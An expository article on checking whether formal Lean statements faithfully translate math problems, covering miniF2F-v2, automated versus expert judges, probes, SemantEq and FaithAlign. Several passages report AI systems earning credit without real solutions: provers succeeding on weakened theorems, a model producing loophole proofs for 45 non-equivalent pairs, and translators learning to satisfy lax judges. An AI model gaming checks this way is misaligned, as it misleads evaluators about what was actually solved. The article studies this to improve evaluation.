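One of the corrected problems, from the AMC 12 contest of 2000, asks for the largest value of AMC + AM + MC + AC, where A, M and C are non-negative integers that add up to 12. The answer is 112, which the expression reaches when all three numbers are 4. But the original Lean statement required only a proof that the expression is at most 112, so a prover didn't have to show that it can equal 112.

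MiniF2F-v2 comes in two versions. In the simplified version, the prose includes the answer whenever the Lean statement does. The competition version restores the contest wording of IMO and AMC problems and leaves out the answer. In the Lean statement for the problem above, the greatest value is now 62, 72, 92, 102 or 112, and the prover has to pick one and prove it.

Some of the prose problem statements also needed revision. Another problem is to find x when √(x + √(x + √(x + …))) = 9. Removing the outermost root and x leaves the same infinite expression, so √(x + 9) = 9 and x = 72. The original Lean statement ended at 9 = √(x + 9) and omitted the answer, 72. Two autoformalizers, Herald and Kimina, tried to write out the nested roots and failed. The researchers then replaced the dots with a sequence in which u(n + 1) = √(x + u(n)) and u(n) tends to 9. Kimina translated this version correctly,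 but Herald still didn't.

### Credit for an easier theorem

Ospanov and colleagues scored the whole system under two rules. The first gives credit for every accepted proof. The second, which they call the Olympiad setting, gives none if the theorem is much easier than the original problem. The table shows the results on the 244 test problems with Kimina's translations and two small provers.

| Version of miniF2F | Kimina-Prover, all proofs | Kimina-Prover, Olympiad setting | Goedel-V2, all proofs | Goedel-V2, Olympiad setting |
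|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.2% | 35.2% | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| Simplified | 62.3% | 58.6% | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| Competition | 56.1% | 52.0% | 65.6% | 61.5% |

The paper's summary compares 70% on the corrected problems with 40% on the original ones, but these figures seem to come from different provers. Goedel-V2's score rises from 49% on the original problems to 70% on the corrected ones, which is still a large gain given that only the test changed.

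On the original problems, the stricter rule removes 69 of Goedel-V2's 189 proofs. Bad translations can't account for all of these, because experts judged 90.6% of Kimina's translations of the same problems faithful, so only about 23 of the 244 were wrong. At least 46 of the 69 removed proofs were apparently for statements that the experts had accepted.

The paper doesn't explain this difference. One likely cause is that miniF2F's prose sometimes differed from the contest problem, so even a perfect translation would give the wrong theorem. Kimina may also have learned some of the original Lean statements during training, as the researchers suspect. When it made one translation per problem, its accuracy fell from 88.1% on the original test problems to 79.5% on the simplified version, while the accuracy of o4-mini, a general-purpose model, rose from 46.3% to 51.6%.

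### Human and automated judges

The 97% reported for Herald came from an automated check. One language model translates the Lean statement back into prose, and another compares the meaning of that prose with the original. Ospanov and colleagues ran this check with a newer model for the comparison, and also had Lean experts check the translations.

| Translations of the original test problems | Accepted by the automated judge | Accepted by experts | Wrong statements accepted by the judge, per 100 problems |
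|---|---|---|---|
| Herald | 97.5% | 62.7% | 35 to 37 |
| Kimina | 98.4% | 90.6% | 8 to 9 |

The last column follows from the other two. For Herald, the experts accepted 62.7 of every 100 statements and rejected the other 37.3. Even if the judge accepted every statement the experts did, it must also have accepted 34.8 that they rejected. At most, it accepted all 37.3 of the rejected statements.

These figures probably make the judge look worse than it is, because the experts checked only the first of the 128 translations that compiled, while the judge may have accepted a later and better one. But giving the judge 128 translations to check also makes a wrong acceptance more likely. If it wrongly accepts 5% of bad translations, independently, the chance that it accepts at least one of 128 bad translations is 1 − 0.95¹²⁸, or 99.9%.

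With only one translation per problem, the judge accepted 58.6% of Kimina's translations and the experts accepted 88.1%, so at least 29 of every 100 translations were good ones that the judge rejected. An accuracy figure for a translator therefore means little unless we know how many translations the judge could choose from.

A wrong statement that the judge accepts can raise the formal pass rate (F). With Herald's translations, Goedel-V2 proved 132 theorems on the original test set, but only 90 of them earned credit in the Olympiad setting. The other 42, almost a third, were much too easy.

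### A definition of faithfulness

A test of faithfulness can't just compare a translation with one correct answer, because a problem usually has several correct formal statements. In one miniF2F problem, the hypothesis is r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and the goal is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. The original Lean version is false because Mathlib defines r^(1/3) for negative r through complex numbers, which gives half the cube root of |r|. Some negative r therefore satisfies the hypothesis, although r³ + 1/r³ is negative. Ospanov and colleagues give three corrections that look quite different in Lean: require r to be non-negative, define the ordinary cube root separately, or add a hypothesis that excludes negative solutions.

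Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, propose a definition that allows for this. Let N be a problem in prose, and imagine all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as expressing it, each with some probability. Call this distribution D. A formal statement F is *ε-faithful* to N if

Pr[T ⊢ F ↔ I] ≥ 1 − ε, where I is drawn at random from D.

T is the background theory, here Lean with mathlib, and ⊢ means "proves". If ε is 0.05, F must be provably equivalent to at least 95% of the acceptable versions, weighted by probability. Nobody can write down D, so a program can only estimate whether a statement meets the definition.

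The definition also has a serious flaw, which one of their own examples brings out. The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a non-empty compact set attains its maximum. Here is a faithful version, without its proof:

```
theorem max_attained {K : Set ℝ} (hK : IsCompact K)
    (hne : K.Nonempty) {f : ℝ → ℝ} (hf : ContinuousOn f K) :
    ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Now swap the two quantifiers in the last line:

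```
    ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

This means only that every y has some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), which is trivial because x can be y. Mohammad and Sheikh rightly call it unfaithful. But Lean can prove both this theorem and the extreme value theorem, and any two provable theorems imply each other, since a proof of I also proves "if F, then I". So the trivial theorem is provably equivalent to every acceptable version of the extreme value theorem, which makes it perfectly faithful under the definition.

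For any theorem that mathlib can prove, the definition likewise rules out false translations but accepts every true one, however irrelevant.

### Compiling, translating back and probing

Mohammad and Sheikh also measured how well several tests catch wrong statements. They introduced errors into Lean statements that had expert-checked versions, using fixed rules such as dropping a hypothesis or swapping quantifiers. Each test had to find the wrong statements while flagging only about 3% of the faithful ones.

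The last column of the table is a calculation from their figures. It assumes that 19.4% of the translations are wrong before testing, the rate they found for a leading autoformalizer, and that the tests catch that autoformalizer's errors as often as they catch the artificial ones.

| Test | What it flags | Wrong statements caught | Wrong statements per 100 that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | Code that Lean can't process | 11.4% | 18 |
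| Text overlap | Wording far from a reference statement | 30.1% | 15 |
| Provability | Statements that a short search can't prove | 41.2% | 13 |
| Translating back | Prose that differs from the original | 58.9% | 9 |
| Model as judge | Statements that a language model calls unfaithful | 63.3% | 8 |
| Probes | Unexpected consequences | 89.6% | 3 |

Compiling is necessary but shows almost nothing about meaning. Both versions of the extreme value theorem compile.

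Back-translation, the method behind the 97% reported for Herald, can miss errors that aren't visible in the notation. If n is a natural number, Lean drops the remainders from the divisions in 1/2 < n/9, but a translator could easily render the condition as an ordinary inequality between fractions. The back-translation would then match the original problem even though the Lean statement doesn't. According to Ospanov and colleagues, the automated judge also dismissed small differences that changed the meaning.

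The method with the best results uses *probes*. A language model writes some statements that should follow from the problem and some that shouldn't, and a short automatic proof search tests which ones follow from the Lean statement. To improve the probes, Mohammad and Sheikh introduce an error into the problem, such as dropping a hypothesis, and ask the model for statements that distinguish the altered version from the original. One candidate translation of "a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous" left out "closed", and a probe about 1/x on the open interval (0, 1) exposed the omission.

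This works when the wrong translation is false, as it is there. If the theorem and its wrong translation are both provable, correctly labeled probes can't expose the error. A probe that should follow from the theorem is itself provable, so it also follows from the wrong translation. A probe that shouldn't follow isn't provable, so it can't follow from the wrong translation either. The swapped version of the extreme value theorem would therefore pass if the model labeled its probes correctly.

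So the 89.6% may depend on how many of the artificial errors made a statement false, or on probes with the wrong labels. The paper's summary also needs careful reading because it attributes the 41.2% to compiling, and the paper describes a collection of 2,183 pairs although the counts in its table add up to 2,132. On 384 translations by a language model, the probes agreed with experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other. That result is more relevant to real translators, but the sample is small.

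### Proving equivalence to a reference statement

If someone has already written a trusted formal statement, called the *reference*, a program can try to prove that a new statement is equivalent to it. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, explain why this test needs restrictions. Mathlib contains proofs that 5 is prime and that √2 is irrational, so each statement implies the other, and an unrestricted test would treat them as translations of the same problem. Stronger provers make the unrestricted test less reliable, because they can prove more pairs of unrelated theorems separately.

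An earlier test, BEq, limits the search to prevent this. To check that statement P implies statement Q, it assumes P and looks for a proof of Q, first by searching for a single library lemma and then by using a language model restricted to eleven tactics. It then repeats the check in the other direction. A variant called BEq+ uses fixed strategies instead of a language model. Both check whether the name of P appears in the proof, though BEq+ does so in only one of its strategies.

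Li and colleagues found two ways around these limits. A tactic may prove Q from the library alone, without using P, or P's name may appear in a proof that doesn't need P.

SemantEq limits a proof of equivalence to four kinds of step, rather than limiting how a program searches for the proof. Two statements count as equivalent only if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other.

| Step | Example |
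|---|---|
| Logical rearrangement | "A and B" becomes "B and A" |
| Rewriting with a library equation or equivalence | "n is even" becomes "2 divides n" |
| Change of variables | A claim about all x becomes the claim about x = 3 |
| Weakening | "A and B" becomes "A" |

The last two steps usually lose information, so the test needs a chain in each direction. Suppose the reference concludes "A" and the translation concludes "A and B". Dropping B leads from the translation to the reference, but no permitted step simply adds B in the other direction. The test therefore rejects the pair, and the chain from the translation to the reference shows that the translation is the stronger statement.

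A program called SemantEq-Eval searches for such chains and then inspects the proof term that Lean checks. One of its checks is to retry the proof without the assumed statement and reject the proof if it still works. Li and colleagues compared SemantEq-Eval with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, a collection of human-labeled translations. SemantEq-Eval accepted 242 pairs, all of them equivalent, while BEq+ accepted 238, of which 10 were not equivalent.

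The share of equivalent pairs that SemantEq-Eval found depends on the labels. Under the original labels, 471 pairs were equivalent, and it found 51.4% of them. The researchers then changed 102 labels to "not equivalent", which raised the figure to 65.6%. A person made every final decision, but 88 of the changes began with pairs that the researchers' own programs hadn't accepted, so the higher figure may overstate how well SemantEq-Eval performs. It made no false acceptances under either set of labels, though Li and colleagues know of one on other data.

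They also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to write the proofs. When the prompt put no limits on its methods, the model proved both directions for 45 of 104 pairs that weren't equivalent. An auditing program based on the four steps rejected all 45. When the prompt asked for faithful proofs, the audit accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs and none of the 104 non-equivalent ones. A stronger prover can therefore help with this test if a separate program decides which proofs count.

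Li and colleagues concede that, under this definition, a library equivalence with the right hypotheses could connect any two provable statements, so their programs add further restrictions. A rejection doesn't show that two statements differ, since the search may have failed. If the reference contains a mistake, a translation with the same mistake passes.

An evaluator with a trusted reference statement could give it directly to the prover, as miniF2F and PutnamBench do. The equivalence test is useful when the system is also being tested on translating the problem. The evaluator can then hide the reference, let the system write and prove its own statement, and check that the two statements match. The test can't be used on a problem that nobody has formalized, because it needs a reference.

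### Matching phrase by phrase

Without a reference, a judge has to compare the Lean code with the prose. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison more precise by splitting it into parts. The judge links each phrase of the problem to the matching piece of Lean and labels the link faithful or unfaithful, and one unfaithful link makes the whole statement unfaithful. If a phrase has no counterpart, the judge has to decide whether it is a hypothesis missing from the Lean code or a harmless remark.

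The FaithAlign benchmark has 460 pairs of prose and Lean with 4,982 links. It includes the surrounding material that fixes the meaning of each problem. An exercise from a linear algebra textbook shows why this is needed. The exercise concerns a vector space V but doesn't specify whether its scalars are real or complex. Earlier, the book explains that its results cover both. The Lean version in ProofNet, an expert-curated benchmark, used only complex scalars, and a second group of experts later judged it unfaithful and corrected it. Someone who compared the Lean code with the exercise alone would have had no reason to object.

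GPT-6 Astra did best of the eight models tested at finding faults, but it found every fault in only 34.3% of the faulty statements, and in 4.5% of those with two or more. It was much better at judging whether a statement was faithful, with an average accuracy of 93.1% across faithful and unfaithful statements. Repairing a statement requires finding all its faults, but for scoring it's enough to find one and discard the statement. If the accuracy were 93.1% on both kinds of statement and 19.4% of translations were wrong, fewer than 2 in every 100 accepted statements would be wrong.

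But that assumes the judge has the right context, which people assembled by hand for FaithAlign. Feng and colleagues also removed the prose context from 146 items. In 85 of them, the Lean statement was faithful under one reading of what remained and unfaithful under another. Astra identified only 28.2% of these as undecidable. For 52 of the 85, it judged both readings correctly when they were spelled out, but gave a definite verdict every time when they were not. It seems to have assumed one reading without detecting the ambiguity.

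People find this work difficult too. Four experts spent about eight person-months annotating the 606 items, or roughly two hours per item. A second annotator reviewed every item, and the final versions kept 81.9% of the original links and labels.

### Why the check can't be fully formal

Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, argue that a fully formal and automatic check of faithfulness "appears impossible even in principle". A program can prove two formal statements equivalent because exact rules fix what each means, but ordinary language has no such rules. Someone would first have to translate the prose into a formal statement, and that translation would also need checking.

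They therefore distinguish the *equivalence criterion*, which defines what it means for the prose and the formal statement to agree, from the *validation criterion*, a test a computer can run, which only approximates the first. Every test above relies on some informal judgment. SemantEq needs a reference that someone accepted as faithful, probes need a model to decide what follows from the prose, and ε-faithfulness depends on what competent mathematicians would accept.

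Defenders of formal scores can reply that this doesn't make the judgment unreliable. Final-answer accuracy (A) and the valid-proof rate (V) also depend on someone reading the problem correctly. Mathematicians usually agree on what a contest problem means, and experts can find most mistakes in a Lean statement by comparing it with the problem.

Provers can find some of the remaining mistakes by refuting faulty statements, as they have in Formal Conjectures. Ospanov and colleagues also refuted the original cube-root statement in Lean. An accepted proof rules out that kind of mistake, but an unexpectedly short proof is a reason to reread the statement.

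These checks reduce the error, but some mistakes pass all of them. The researchers checked every statement in miniF2F-v2 by hand and proved each one in Lean, yet one of the competition versions printed in the paper still has the wrong answer options. The AMC problem asks for the value of an expression with logarithms, and its options include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, but the Lean statement lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The correct answer, 2, is on both lists, so the theorem is provable and proving it did not reveal the mistake.

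Experts can also disagree about what "faithful" means. A 1990 AIME problem asks for the positive solution of an equation with three fractions. The original Lean version assumed that none of the denominators is zero. Ospanov and colleagues removed these assumptions because the contest didn't state them and they help the prover. But on paper, a fraction only makes sense if its denominator isn't zero, so another expert could reasonably prefer the original. More review won't settle a case like this, so benchmark makers have to choose a rule and publish it.

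### Evidence for using machine-written statements

A benchmark with machine-written statements can be useful without a proof that every statement is faithful, as long as its error rate is known and small compared with the score differences people want to interpret. If 5% of the statements are faulty, the faults can change a score by up to five points, so they may account for all of a three-point lead.

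The most useful evidence would be an expert review of a random sample of formal statements, in which the experts have the source material and don't know which statements a prover has proved. If they find no faults in 100 statements, the true error rate is probably below 3%, and if they find none in 300, it is probably below 1%. miniF2F's makers estimated that reviewing a statement takes seven and a half minutes, so reviewing 300 would take about 38 hours. Problems that depend on a textbook would take longer.

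The experts should also review a sample of the statements that provers have proved, because weakened statements are easier to prove and so make up a larger share of that group. Suppose 5% of the statements are so weak that a prover proves all of them, and it proves 10% of the rest. Out of 100 statements, it proves 5 weak ones and 9.5 good ones, so about a third of its accepted proofs should not count as solutions. When Bourigault and colleagues read the accepted proofs for machine-translated school problems, they judged only about 43% faithful.

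If a translator makes 128 attempts and an automated judge picks one, the experts need to check the one it picked, because the judge's accuracy on single translations doesn't apply when it chooses among many. The judge also shouldn't be one that developers used to train the translator. Li and colleagues point out that a translator trained against a judge that accepts unfaithful statements learns to write them.

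Finally, the benchmark's makers should finalize the statements before any prover sees them, and drop problems whose meaning the experts can't agree on. They should also try to prove and refute every statement, but keep those where both attempts fail, since these may just be hard. Discarding them would leave only problems that current provers can already solve.
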